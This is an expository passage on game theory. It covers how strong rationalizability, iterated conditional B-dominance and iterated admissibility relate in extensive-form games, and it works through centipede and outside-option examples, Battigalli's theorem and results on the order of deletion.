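Ben-Porath showed in 1997 that, in generic games of perfect information, the outcomes possible under this assumption are those that survive one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies, followed by repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones. The first round uses weak dominance because each player's plan must be rational at every point the plan allows play to reach. The later rounds use only strict dominance because players can use each other's rationality to rule out plans only at the start of the game. In the ordinary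 centipede game, this procedure leaves Ann with A and BE, and Bob with C and DG.

Strong belief restores the prediction of A there, but only after four rounds, in which ICBD deletes DH, BF, DG and BE in that order. Going in (B) is rational for Ann if she expects DG, so it does not show that she doubts Bob's rationality. Bob can still believe that she is rational and expects G, and therefore that she will choose E, so he replies with C. Here strong belief supports both the outcome of backward induction and its plan for Bob.

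### Battigalli's theorem

The agreement on outcomes holds in every finite game of perfect information with *no relevant ties*. A game has no relevant ties if, for any two different endings, the player who moves where the paths to them split is not indifferent between them.

Other ties are allowed. In Reny's game, for example, Bob gets 0 after both A and H. This tie is not relevant because the two paths split at the start, where Ann chooses, and she gets 3 from one ending and 4 from the other.

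Battigalli proved that in every such game all strongly rationalizable strategies lead to the unique outcome of backward induction. Common strong belief in rationality is therefore enough for that outcome in a belief-complete type structure, and Battigalli and Siniscalchi point out that a finite number of layers suffices. Robert Aumann had earlier derived the outcome from common knowledge of rationality. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) shows that Aumann's result, too, needs only the absence of relevant ties. Aumann's model describes what players know before the game begins, so it does not specify how Bob would revise his beliefs after B, whereas Battigalli's theorem allows for such revisions.

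Guarino proved the ordinal version, in which ICBD replaces strong rationalizability, by carrying out an idea Battigalli had outlined in a 1997 footnote. Battigalli wrote that one could modify strong rationalizability so that only rankings are common knowledge, and that a lemma of Börgers' would then show that the modified version is equivalent to iterated deletion of weakly dominated strategies in games without relevant ties.

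### The proof through weak dominance

The easy part of the theorem is that only one outcome can survive. Suppose that several did. Take a last point from which play can still reach more than one of them, so that each remaining move there leads to a single surviving outcome. The player moving there is not indifferent between these outcomes, so a plan that leads to a worse one is inferior at this point whatever the player believes, and the procedure would delete it. We still have to show that the surviving outcome is the one backward induction selects.

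Guarino does this with a result by Leslie Marx and Jeroen Swinkels from 1997. It concerns games that satisfy *transference of decision-maker indifference*. Write ζ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for the outcome when player i uses sᵢ and the others use s₋ᵢ. The condition is that, for all strategies sᵢ and tᵢ of any player i and every s₋ᵢ,

if player i is indifferent between ζ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) and ζ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ), then so is every other player.

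In words, if a player can switch plans without affecting their own payoff, the switch does not affect anyone else's either.

A game without relevant ties always satisfies this condition. Suppose that Ann switches from one plan to another while Bob's plan stays fixed. If the outcome changes, the old and new paths must split at one of Ann's moves, because Bob's plan is the same in both cases. Without relevant ties, Ann cannot be indifferent between the two outcomes. So if she is indifferent to the switch, the outcome has not changed, and Bob is indifferent too.

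The condition matters because, without it, the order in which weakly dominated strategies are deleted can affect the result. Two of Bob's plans may be equally good for him against everything Ann might still do, while Ann does much better against one than the other. What Ann does can then depend on which plan is deleted first. Under the Marx-Swinkels condition, whenever Bob is indifferent between two plans, Ann is also indifferent to which he uses. Marx and Swinkels proved that every order of deletion then leads to the same outcomes, provided deletion continues until no weakly dominated strategy remains.

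To apply this result, we have to show that ICBD is one such order. Suppose that some plan t weakly dominates s against the opponents' remaining strategies. Then t does better against at least one of these, so the two plans' paths split at one of the player's own moves, h. The plans lead to different outcomes against every remaining strategy that reaches h, so the player is never indifferent. Since t is never worse, it is strictly better against all of these strategies. So t strictly dominates s at h, and ICBD deletes s. ICBD deletes C this way in the second round of Reny's game, because DG ties with C only against A, which never reaches Bob's first move.

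Conversely, ICBD deletes only strategies that are weakly dominated in the full table. If s is conditionally B-dominated at h, some plan t weakly dominates it there. The plan that follows t from h onwards and s everywhere else then never does worse than s and sometimes does better.

However, this combined plan may no longer be available. Guarino states the lemma for every restriction, but it fails in the small game from Chen and Micali, where each of two remaining plans was better after one of the opponent's moves. The lemma does hold for the restrictions that ICBD produces. If ICBD has deleted the combined plan, we can replace it with one that weakly dominated it when it was deleted. The replacement does at least as well against every remaining opposing strategy. If ICBD has deleted the replacement too, we repeat the step. The replacements never repeat, so we eventually reach a plan that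 ICBD has kept, and it weakly dominates s.

So in games without relevant ties, each round of ICBD deletes exactly the weakly dominated strategies. Backward induction corresponds to another order of deletion, in which rejecting a move at some point means deleting all the plans that reach this point and choose that move. In Reny's game this removes DH, BF, DG and BE in that order, and each is weakly dominated when it is removed. For instance, once DH is gone, BE weakly dominates BF, because both give Ann 1 against C, but against DG she gets 2 from BE and 0 from BF.

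This order leaves A and C, while ICBD leaves A and DG. The Marx-Swinkels theorem requires the outcomes to be the same, but not the surviving plans. The outcomes are the same here because Bob's plan has no effect once Ann chooses A. In *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games*, Apt and Simon (2023) say that they found only proof sketches in the literature for the claim that deletion can imitate backward induction, and that they have since supplied a detailed proof.

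### Other proofs

Battigalli's original proof was much less direct. Following Reny, it used the "fully stable sets" of Kohlberg and Mertens, sets of equilibria that withstand small changes to the game. Every such set still contains a fully stable set after one deletes weakly dominated strategies, and also contains an equilibrium with the same outcome as some backward induction solution. Without relevant ties, all equilibria in a connected group lead to the same ending, so the deletions never eliminate the backward induction outcome. Battigalli wrote "I am not aware of more intuitive proofs of this result", but mentioned the work of Marx and Swinkels as a possible alternative.

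Guarino lists three later constructive proofs, which do not need stable sets. Aviad Heifetz and Perea gave one in 2015, working directly with the rounds of strong rationalizability. Perea's 2018 proof explains most clearly why forward induction leads to the same outcome as backward induction. It treats strong belief as a rule for deleting strategies, then shows that the order of deletion does not affect the outcome and that backward induction is one possible order. Emiliano Catonini obtained the theorem in 2020 as a corollary of a more general result about players who also share a belief about the path of play. If this belief is compatible with strong belief in rationality, adding it can only narrow the set of predicted outcomes. The theorem also follows from Chen and Micali's work on the order of deletion in conditional dominance.

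### Risk attitudes can still affect plans

In a game of perfect information without relevant ties, attitudes to risk do not affect the outcome, since ICBD and strong rationalizability both lead to the one that backward induction selects. They can still affect players' plans, even though players always know what has happened. Battigalli reports a three-player game by Faruk Gul and Reny that shows this for iterated weak dominance. The following payoffs, which give the same pattern of deletions, show it for ICBD as well.

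Ann can stay out and get 2, or go in. If she goes in, Bob can stop, which gives Ann 1 and him 2, or go left or right, which gives the move back to Ann. Ann can then stop, which gives her 1, or pass to a third player, Carol. Carol has two moves, and she prefers the one that gives Ann 0 to the one that gives Ann 3. If Bob goes left, he gets 0 if Ann stops and 5 if she passes and Carol makes her preferred move. If he goes right, he gets 1 and 6 instead.

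The first round deletes Carol's inferior moves. It also deletes Ann's plan of going in and stopping whichever way Bob goes, since this can't give her more than 1. She may still plan to go in and pass after left, after right or after both, hoping Carol will give her 3. Bob doesn't know which of these she plans, so left might give him 0 and right might give him 1, and neither is always better than stopping. But tossing a coin between them gives him at least 3 on average against each of Ann's remaining plans.

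If Bob's utilities are known, the second round of iterated conditional dominance therefore deletes his option of stopping, but the second round of ICBD does not. In that round, Ann can no longer hope for 3 from Carol, so both procedures delete all her plans for going in and she stays out. No later round tests Bob's plans, so stopping remains an option for him only under ICBD.

Battigalli also identified a large class of games in which this cannot happen, including all centipede games and all games in which no player moves more than once on any path. If such a game has no relevant ties, strong rationalizability and iterated weak dominance (with or without mixtures) delete the same strategies in every round.

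### What ties do

Another of Battigalli's examples shows that relevant ties can make the theorem fail. Ann chooses L or R. Bob sees her choice and answers L with l or r, and R with l′ or r′. He is indifferent between his two answers in each case, but Ann is not. Suppose she gets 3 after L and l, 0 after L and r, 2 after R and l′, and 1 after R and r′.

ICBD deletes nothing here. Bob is indifferent between l and r, and Ann's best choice is L if she expects l and R if she expects r. All four endings are possible, including the one in which Ann plays L, Bob answers r and she gets 0.

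With ties, backward induction can also select more than one outcome. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) gives a rule for finding them all. The worst case of a move is the lowest payoff the mover can get from the outcomes that backward induction allows after it. Of these outcomes, backward induction allows exactly those that give the mover at least the highest worst case among the available moves. In the example, Ann's worst case is 0 after L and 1 after R, so she must get at least 1. Backward induction therefore allows the outcomes that give her 3, 2 and 1, but not the one that gives her 0.

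The two methods disagree because backward induction, as an equilibrium method, requires Ann to predict Bob's answer correctly. ICBD requires only that she expect a rational answer, and both answers are rational. Without relevant ties, Bob would have only one rational answer, so Ann would predict correctly by expecting a rational one. The tie also lets Bob influence Ann. If he does better after R than after L, he can announce that he would answer L with r. The threat is credible because he would lose nothing by carrying it out.

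A game can have a unique backward induction solution that deleting weakly dominated strategies fails to single out. In an infinite game from Apt and Simon, one player names a number from 0 to 100. If the number is below 100, the player receives that amount. If it is 100, a second player decides whether the first gets 100 or nothing, and the second player's own payoff is the same either way. In the only backward induction solution, the first player names 100 and the second lets them have it. If the second player were going to refuse, the first would want the largest number below 100, and there isn't one. But no deletion of weakly dominated strategies removes the second player's plan to refuse.

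Ties are not a problem when the other players are indifferent to how the mover breaks them. Apt and Simon prove that deleting weakly dominated strategies can still reach the backward induction outcome if, in every subgame, each player gets the same payoff in all backward induction solutions. Every finite game that satisfies the Marx-Swinkels condition meets this requirement. One example is a two-player game in which the players rank the outcomes in exactly opposite order, so whenever one is indifferent between two outcomes, the other is too.

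## A game in which the order of elimination matters

In Reny's centipede game, backward induction and ICBD delete strategies in different orders and leave Bob with different plans, but Ann ends the game at her first move either way. A smaller game by Andrés Perea, which Chen and Micali use, as does Guarino, shows how the order can affect which plans survive. Ann first chooses Out or In. Out ends the game and gives her 3 and Bob 0. If she chooses In, she then picks T or D while Bob picks L, C or R.

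| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **O** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **IT** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **ID** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 0 |

### Three results from one table

ICBD deletes everything it can in each round. In the first round it deletes IT, which gives Ann at most 2 while O gives her 3, and R, which is Bob's worst choice against both T and D. ID survives because it is best against R. In the second round, with R gone, ID gives Ann only 1, so ICBD deletes it. ICBD also deletes L in this round because, with IT gone, Bob has to consider only ID, against which C gives him 2 and L gives him 1. O and C are left.

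Now suppose we delete R first and leave IT for later. Against L and C, both IT and ID give Ann less than 3. If we delete IT and ID together, none of her remaining strategies reaches Bob's information set, so his strategies face no further test and both L and C survive.

After deleting R, we could instead delete only ID. Bob then has to consider only IT, against which L gives him 2 and C gives him 1, so we delete C. O then dominates IT, so we delete IT, leaving O and L.

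| Deletions, in order | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| IT and R, then ID and L | O | C |
| R, then IT and ID | O | L or C |
| R, then ID, then C, then IT | O | L |

Bob's plans differ, but Ann stays out in all three cases.

Guarino also reaches O and L, but with a procedure that starts by testing each information set separately. It deletes IT from the table for the start of the game, where O dominates IT, but keeps IT in the table for the situation after In. It also deletes R. With R gone, T gives Ann 2 after In and D gives her 1, so the procedure deletes ID. Bob then expects T and plays L.

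Guarino uses this result to show that ICBD depends on the order of deletion. But the procedure differs from ICBD in more than order, because it keeps a strategy in one table after deleting it from another, as Perea's procedure for common belief in future rationality does. The orders in the table above are clearer evidence, since each deletion there applies to the whole game.

L is also Bob's choice in the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium (one whose plans are still in equilibrium after In). Changing the order of elimination can't always recover a plan from such an equilibrium. In the Battle of the Sexes with an outside option, one subgame-perfect equilibrium includes staying out and answering In with R. But only one deletion is possible at each stage (ID, then R, then O), so the order can't change and R is always eliminated.

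### Why order is harmless when everyone moves once

An operator is *monotone* if, whenever it keeps a strategy in one restriction, it also keeps that strategy in every larger restriction. Guarino uses the outside-option game to show that the operator U of ICBD is not monotone. U deletes ID from the full game because O dominates it. If we remove O and apply U to what remains, U keeps ID, which is then Ann's best reply to R.

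Non-monotonicity alone can't explain why the order matters, because strict dominance in one-shot games is not monotone either, yet the order of deletion does not matter there. For example, if every player has one strategy left, nothing dominates it, however bad it was in the original game. *Direct Proofs of Order Independence* (Apt, 2010) identifies a weaker property that is sufficient for order independence. A dominance relation is *hereditary* if a dominated strategy left in place during one step is still dominated after that step.

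With a hereditary relation, someone who deletes only some of the dominated strategies can delete the rest in the next step and reach the same table as someone who deleted them all at once. Any two first steps from the same table can therefore be continued to a common table. Since a finite game has only finitely many strategies to delete, every order of elimination ends at the same set.

B-dominance in one-shot games is hereditary, meaning that a B-dominated strategy that survives an elimination step is still B-dominated afterwards. Suppose s is B-dominated, and let Q be any nonempty set of opponents' strategies that remain after the step. Some strategy weakly dominates s on Q, and in a finite game we can choose one that no other strategy weakly dominates on Q. This strategy is not B-dominated, so the step did not delete it, and it still weakly dominates s on Q. Apt notes that Börgers proved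 in 1990 that the order of elimination does not matter for B-dominance, but left the proof out of the 1993 article.

In a game with stages, a dominated strategy can stop being dominated if other deletions leave the opponent no strategy that reaches the point where it was dominated. After the first round of ICBD in Perea's game, Ann has O and ID left, and Bob has L and C. Both ID and L are now dominated. If we delete only ID, Ann's one remaining strategy, O, doesn't reach the point where C is better than L, so L is no longer dominated and can't be deleted later.

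### Why the outcomes agree

Chen and Micali proved that the order of elimination never affects the outcomes of conditional dominance with known utilities in finite games with perfect recall and no chance moves. Any two orders, each continued until nothing more can be deleted, may leave different strategies. In each result, a player's strategies belong to the same group if they lead to the same outcome as each other against every combination of the opponents' remaining strategies. The groups in one result correspond one to one with the groups in the other, and corresponding groups produce the same outcomes. In Perea's game, L and C belong to one group once O is Ann's only strategy, so the outcome is the same whichever of them survives.

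The proof replaces conditional dominance with a notion defined without information sets. A strategy t *distinguishably dominates* s if the two lead to different outcomes against at least one remaining combination of opponents' strategies, and t is better for the player in every such case. For example, once IT has been deleted, C distinguishably dominates L, because the two lead to different outcomes only against ID, where C is better. Chen and Micali show that if we start from the full game, both kinds of dominance permit the same orders of deletion.

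Chen and Micali then use the *diamond property*, which requires that if one step leads from X to Y and another leads from X to Z, a further step from each can reach a common W. Deletion alone does not have this property, as the example of ID and L shows. They therefore also allow steps that delete a strategy that always leads to the same outcome as another remaining strategy, or that replace a strategy with such a duplicate. Once ID is deleted, L and C are duplicates, so L can be deleted too, and both orders reach O and C. The extra steps never change which outcomes are possible, so every order of deletion must leave the same possible outcomes.

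The theorem requires starting from the full game. In Chen and Micali's small game, the first player chooses a or b. The second player's plan ce does better after a, and df does better after b. Suppose the first player gets 1 from c, 2 from d, 3 from e and 0 from f. If we start with only ce and df and delete ce, the first player chooses a and the game ends with d. If we delete df instead, the first player chooses b and the game ends with e. But no order of deletion from the full game leads to this starting point, because the better plan cf is never dominated.

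Catonini (2018), in *On non-monotonic strategic reasoning*, proves a related result directly in terms of beliefs, for games in which players always know all earlier moves. One may delete a strategy only if it is not a sequential best reply to any conditional probability system under which the player strongly believes in the opponents' strategies that survived each earlier step. One may delay these deletions, as long as every such strategy is eventually deleted. Every order that meets these conditions gives the same outcomes as strong rationalizability. Catonini credits Perea with an earlier proof.

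To see why, suppose a second order of elimination removes some of the paths of play that the first order leaves. The beliefs that justified following these paths are still available, so a player would leave them only for a deviation that is more profitable however the others react. The others did not expect this deviation, so they may respond with any continuation that has survived so far. Catonini shows, by induction on the length of the remaining game, that the first order would then also have kept a path through the deviation. This contradicts the assumption that the player had left the first order's paths.

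Both theorems assume known utilities. Guarino's discussion of Perea's game gives no analogous theorem for ICBD, but one follows from Chen and Micali's theorem and the utility function −K^(−n(z)), where n(z) is the rank of outcome z. With these utilities, conditional B-dominance and conditional dominance delete the same strategies from any restriction, including restrictions that ICBD would never produce if it deleted every dominated strategy in each round. Every order of deleting conditionally B-dominated strategies is therefore also an order of deleting conditionally dominated strategies in the game with these utilities, and all such orders give the same outcomes.

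### The order as a theory of surprise

In Perea's game, unlike in a one-shot game, the order of deletion matters because it affects how Bob interprets a move he did not expect. Entering gives Ann at most 2 unless Bob plays R, so her unexpected entry shows that she is irrational or is not certain that Bob is rational, as in Reny's centipede game.

Under ICBD, Bob still believes that Ann is rational when she enters. He concludes that she hopes for R and will play D, so he chooses C. In the order that ends with L, he still believes that she expects a rational reply, and treats her entry as a mistake. He therefore expects her to play T, which is better for her than D against both of his rational replies. If we delete IT and ID together, the procedure does not determine what he should believe, and both L and C remain.

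The rounds of elimination match the layers of common strong belief in rationality only if each round deletes every dominated strategy. An analyst who wants to know Bob's plan must therefore delete strategies this way, but one who only wants to know the outcome can delete them in any order.

The players do not even have to use the same order of elimination. In a three-player example from Chen and Micali, Ann can stop and get 3 or pass to Bob. Bob can stop, giving Ann 1 and himself 2, or pass to Carol. Carol then chooses either 4 for Ann and 1 for herself or 1 for Ann and 2 for herself. Bob gets 1 either way.

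If we first delete Carol's worse move and then Ann's option of passing, Bob keeps both his plans. If we first delete Bob's option of passing and then Ann's, Carol keeps both her moves. So if Bob reasons in the first way and Carol in the second, Bob might plan to pass and Carol might plan to give Ann 4. Together, these plans would make passing worthwhile for Ann, although no single order leaves both. But every order deletes her option of passing, so she stops. Chen and Micali state that, in general, the possible outcomes are the same even if each player uses their own order.

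### Extra beliefs can change the prediction or narrow it

With strong belief, an additional assumption about the players' beliefs can replace one prediction with another, whereas under common belief in rationality in one-shot games it leaves fewer possible outcomes. In the outside-option game, the custom that Bob gets his way leads Ann to stay out, which ICBD excludes without the custom. Brandenburger, Danieli and Friedenberg (2021), in *The Implications of Finite-Order Reasoning*, find a similar discrepancy with finitely many layers of strong belief, where some type structures allow behaviour that the corresponding rounds of strong rationalizability rule out.

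Catonini attributes the problem to restrictions on players' beliefs about behaviour off the path of play. The custom concerns what Bob would do if Ann entered. It leads Ann to stay out, so further rounds of reasoning no longer test whether Bob's choice after In would make sense.

Catonini proved that a shared belief in a particular path of play, held for as long as the observed moves allow, can't introduce new outcomes. But it may rule out every outcome. For example, suppose Ann and Bob agree on Out in the outside-option game but say nothing about what would follow In. Forward induction still leads Bob to L and Ann to IT. Bob then can't believe both that Ann will keep the agreement and that she will use her only surviving strategy, so none of his strategies survives the next round, and the agreement is incompatible with this kind of reasoning.

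Catonini's result about paths also assumes known utilities, and considering only the utility function that reproduces ICBD does not settle the ordinal case. The beliefs that justify a strategy under that function may be ones the agreement excludes, while another utility function might justify the same strategy with beliefs the agreement allows.

Battigalli and Catonini (2024), in *Monotonicity and Robust Implementation Under Forward-Induction Reasoning*, prove a similar result for players who do not know each other's preferences. Their result covers restrictions on players' initial beliefs about each other's *types*, meaning their private information about payoffs. In their example, whose players we call Ann and Bob, only Ann knows whether her type is x, y or z. She sends message m or m′, and Bob responds to m with a or b and to m′ with c, d or e. Each cell gives Ann's utility and then Bob's.

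| Ann's type | m, a | m, b | m′, c | m′, d | m′, e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **y** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **z** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

Without any restriction, type x never sends m′ because it always gives her 0. If Bob sees m′, he therefore rules out x and has no reason to choose e. Type y then gets 0 from m′ and 1 from m, so she sends m. Bob can now attribute m′ only to z, and responds with c. Type z would then get 0 from m′, so she sends m too. As a result, Ann sends m whatever her type, Bob responds to m with a or b, and he would respond to m′ with c.

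Now suppose Bob is initially certain that Ann is type z. He would respond to m with b only if m surprised him, which means he was certain z would send m′. He would then have planned to respond to m′ with c, so he can combine b with c but not with d or e. Sending m is therefore better for z than sending m′ against every plan Bob might have, so z stops sending m′ before y does. If Bob receives m′, he must now attribute it to y, and he responds with d. He expects z to send m and responds to it with a.

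The restriction leaves only one of the two possible paths, m followed by a. Yet it changes Bob's response to m′ from c to d, which was impossible without the restriction. His response changes because the deletions occur in a different order, as in Perea's game. Battigalli and Catonini prove that tightening the restrictions on initial beliefs about types never adds a path, whatever Ann's type.

They apply this result to the design of rules for auctions and other collective decisions. A designer may not know what the participants believe about each other's preferences. If strong rationalizability without restrictions leaves only the intended outcome for every combination of types, additional initial beliefs about those types can't lead participants who reason by forward induction to a different outcome.

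## Where iterated admissibility and strong rationalizability disagree

In games without relevant ties, such as Reny's centipede game, ICBD and iterated admissibility, the repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies, remove the same plans in every round. Iterated admissibility is older, and it is easier to run because it uses only the full table, not the tree. In other games the two can disagree, because iterated admissibility describes players who are cautious as well as rational. A counterexample published in 2024 showed that this caution can allow an outcome that strong rationalizability excludes. Game theorists had long conjectured that it could only narrow the set of outcomes that strong rationalizability allows.

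### Running iterated admissibility

The procedure starts from the full set of strategy combinations:

- A⁰ = S.
- For every n ≥ 0, Aᵢⁿ⁺¹ contains the strategies in Aᵢⁿ that no strategy in Aᵢⁿ weakly dominates against the opponents' strategies in A₋ᵢⁿ.
- A^∞, the set of combinations that survive, is the intersection of all the Aⁿ.

Guarino lets only pure strategies dominate, since rankings alone cannot compare mixtures. Authors who take utilities as given usually let mixtures dominate too. In the game where Ann has two gambles, T and M, and a safe choice, D, she keeps D if only pure strategies can dominate, but D is deleted if mixtures can also dominate and the middle outcome is worth less than 1/2.

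In the Battle of the Sexes with an outside option, iterated admissibility deletes ID, R and O in the same three rounds as ICBD. Only the reason for deleting R differs. Once ID is deleted, L weakly dominates R in the full table, because L and R give Bob the same payoff against O and L gives him a higher payoff against IT.

ICBD could delete R only after restricting the table to Bob's information set, because B-dominance also tests the case in which Bob is certain of O, where R ties. Weak dominance can delete R from the full table, because it allows a tie in the row for O when R does worse in another row.

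This indifference to ties also makes iterated admissibility delete more than ICBD in some one-shot games.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **b** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Ann's strategy b gives her the same payoff as a against L and a lower payoff against R, so b is weakly dominated and iterated admissibility deletes it. Bob then prefers R, which leaves only a and R. ICBD deletes nothing, because b is a best reply if Ann is certain of L, and L is a best reply if Bob expects b. The strategies b and L form an equilibrium, and Ann does better in it than in the outcome that iterated admissibility selects.

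### The order of deletion can change the outcome

Under ICBD, the order of deletion can affect the surviving plans but never the outcomes. Iterated admissibility offers no such guarantee. Guarino refers to an example from a textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

M weakly dominates both T and B. If we delete only T first, R weakly dominates L, because the two tie against M and R does better against B. After we delete L, Ann gets 2. If we delete only B first, L weakly dominates R, and Ann gets 1. If we delete T and B together, Bob is indifferent between L and R, and Ann may get 1 or 2.

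The order of deletion matters here because Bob gets 1 against M whatever he does, but his choice affects Ann's payoff. The game therefore violates Marx and Swinkels' condition under which the order does not matter. Iterated admissibility avoids the ambiguity by convention, deleting all weakly dominated strategies in each round. ICBD deletes nothing in this game, since T is as good as M against L, and B is as good as M against R.

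### Why one round is not enough

Within a single round, iterated admissibility is the more demanding test. Every admissible strategy survives the first round of ICBD, as Guarino proved.

We can also prove this with the combined plan that linked the two procedures in games without relevant ties. If ICBD deletes s because t weakly dominates it from some information set onwards, the plan that switches from s to t at that information set weakly dominates s in the full table. This holds even when there are ties, and the combined plan has not yet been deleted.

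When utilities are known, an argument from beliefs also shows that an admissible strategy is optimal at every point in the game that it allows to be reached. *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility Using an "All I Know" Operator* (2019) credits Pearce with the result that a strategy is admissible exactly when it is a best reply to a belief that gives every combination of the opponents' strategies positive probability. Such a belief rules out no move by the opponents, so Bayes' rule determines the player's beliefs at all those points, and the strategy remains optimal under them.

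In one-shot games, though not in general, every strategy that survives iterated admissibility also survives strong rationalizability, which in these games is equivalent to iterated strict dominance. Suppose that every strategy that survives n rounds of iterated admissibility also survives n rounds of iterated strict dominance. A strategy that survives the next round of iterated admissibility is a best reply to a belief about opponents' strategies that have survived n rounds. Those strategies have also survived n rounds of strict dominance, so the same belief justifies keeping the strategy under strict dominance.

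The two procedures can disagree in a game with stages, where a player needs a belief at every information set. After an unexpected move, strong rationalizability requires the player to attribute the move to one of the longest-surviving plans that could have produced it. Iterated admissibility may already have deleted that plan because it was incautious. The player then attributes the move to a different plan and may reply differently.

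*Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (Schipper and Zhou, 2024) presents a game in which the two procedures leave entirely different strategies for the second player. The following payoffs produce the same kind of disagreement. Ann chooses Out or In. If she chooses In, she then picks T or D while Bob picks L, C or R.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **O** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **IT** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
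| **ID** | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

R is Bob's worst choice after In, so both procedures delete it in the first round. Iterated admissibility also deletes ID because O weakly dominates it. The two strategies tie against C, and O does better otherwise. Strong rationalizability keeps ID because Ann might be certain that Bob will play C, which means ID is not B-dominated.

| After round | Left by ICBD | Left by iterated admissibility |
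|---|---|---|
| 1 | O, IT, ID; L, C | O, IT; L, C |
| 2 | O, ID; L, C | O; L |
| 3 | O, ID; C | no change |

In the second round, both procedures delete IT, which was worth choosing only if Bob might play R. In that round, iterated admissibility leaves IT as the only plan for going in that Bob has to consider. L is his best reply to T, so L weakly dominates C. Under ICBD, he also has to consider ID, and after IT is deleted, he has to consider only ID. C is his best reply to D, so ICBD then deletes L. Strong rationalizability gives the same result as ICBD here for all utilities that fit the rankings.

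So L survives every round of iterated admissibility but fails ICBD, even though every admissible strategy passes ICBD's first round. After that round, the procedures apply to different tables, and a strategy that survives in the smaller table does not always survive in the larger one.

### The conjecture about outcomes

In this game, no pair of strategies survives both procedures, since Bob keeps only L under iterated admissibility and only C under ICBD. Both procedures still allow the outcome in which Ann stays out. This is the only outcome under iterated admissibility, but ICBD also allows the one in which she goes in and plays D and Bob plays C. Iterated admissibility also allows strictly fewer outcomes than strong rationalizability in Schipper and Zhou's game.

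Examples like this suggested that the disagreement about plans could affect outcomes only by removing some. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper showed in 2021 that cautious reasoning can keep plans that strong rationalizability excludes, but they conjectured that it would never keep an outcome that strong rationalizability excludes. Guarino describes the underlying conjecture, that iterated admissibility refines strong rationalizability, as longstanding.

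*Iterated Admissibility does not Refine Extensive-form Rationalizability* (Catonini, 2024) refutes the claim that every outcome consistent with iterated admissibility is also consistent with strong rationalizability, by giving an extensive-form game in which one is not. Requiring caution can therefore allow outcomes that forward induction rules out.

The counterexample assumes known utilities and allows a strategy to be dominated by a mixed strategy. Guarino adapted it to the case where only rankings are known by raising Bob's utility at the strategy pair (D, L) from 0 to 1 and treating the utilities as ranks. In the adapted game, iterated admissibility keeps strategy combinations that ICBD deletes. Guarino does not explain why the payoff has to change, but the likely reason is that dominance by a mixed strategy can no longer be used to delete strategies.

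Therefore, neither procedure refines the other in general. In the one-shot game with a and b, ICBD keeps combinations that iterated admissibility deletes, and the reverse happens in the adapted counterexample.

Iterated admissibility is a quick way to look for outcomes consistent with forward induction, because it needs only the full table. If ties or the structure of the tree could make it disagree with strong rationalizability, an analyst must still check any surviving outcome against strong rationalizability, or against ICBD if only the rankings are known.

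### When the outcomes agree

The shortcut does work in many games. *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* (Catonini and De Vito, 2023) reports a 2004 result by Makoto Shimoji that iterated admissibility and strong rationalizability lead to the same outcomes in many games with stages if the payoffs at the ends are generic, meaning free of coincidental ties.

The last game contains such a tie, because Ann gets 2 whether she stays out or plays D against C. If we raise her payoff from D against C to 2.1, O no longer weakly dominates ID, and both procedures delete R, IT, L and O in that order. Ann goes in and plays D, and Bob plays C. If we instead lower the payoff to 1.9, O strictly dominates ID, so both procedures delete ID and R in the first round, and IT and C in the second. Ann stays out, and Bob plans L.

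When D against C gives Ann the same payoff as Out, iterated admissibility gives the same answer as when D against C is slightly worse. Under ICBD, Bob plans C, as he does when D against C is slightly better than Out, but Ann may choose either way. The two procedures disagree because under iterated admissibility a cautious Ann breaks the tie by also considering L and R, against which going in would be a mistake, while under ICBD she is certain of C and has no reason to break it.

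Iterated admissibility and strong rationalizability can also agree on plans. Schipper and Zhou find that the two procedures delete the same strategies in every round in two versions of the Battle of the Sexes with an outside option. The first player's payoff from staying out is 2 in one version and 3 in the other.

### Being cautious and believing in rationality

Iterated admissibility is difficult to derive from the players' beliefs because caution can conflict with belief in the opponents' rationality. To rule out b in the one-shot game, Ann has to consider R possible. More generally, a cautious player considers every strategy of the opponents possible, but a player who believes that the opponents are rational gives their irrational strategies probability zero. With ordinary probabilities, a player cannot be cautious and also believe that the opponents are rational if the opponents have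 any irrational strategies.

Lexicographic beliefs, which Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel formalized, offer a solution. A lexicographic belief is a finite list of probability distributions in order of importance. The player compares their own strategies by expected utility under the first distribution, uses the second only to break ties, and so on down the list. The player considers an opponent's strategy that first gets positive probability later in the list infinitely less likely than one that gets it earlier, but does not rule it out.

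In the Battle of the Sexes with an outside option, Bob's list might start with certainty of O, then of IT, then of ID. L and R tie under the first distribution and L is better under the second, so Bob chooses L and the third is irrelevant. If he put ID before IT, he would choose R. His ranking of the two unlikely plans determines his choice, as his new belief after seeing In did under strong rationalizability.

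The two kinds of belief can lead to different choices. In the game where O ties with ID against C, suppose that Ann is certain of C in her first distribution but considers L in her second. O and ID tie under the first distribution and O does better under the second, so she prefers O. With a conditional probability system, she can be certain of C without considering L, because she has seen nothing to contradict that belief when she makes her first move. O and ID then remain tied.

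Because belief in the opponents' rationality can no longer mean certainty, *Admissibility in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008 and 2023) introduced *assumption*. Roughly, a player assumes an event if she considers every part of it infinitely more likely than the event not occurring. In terms of the list, the event must have probability one in each of the top distributions, which together must cover every part of it, and probability zero in all the distributions below.

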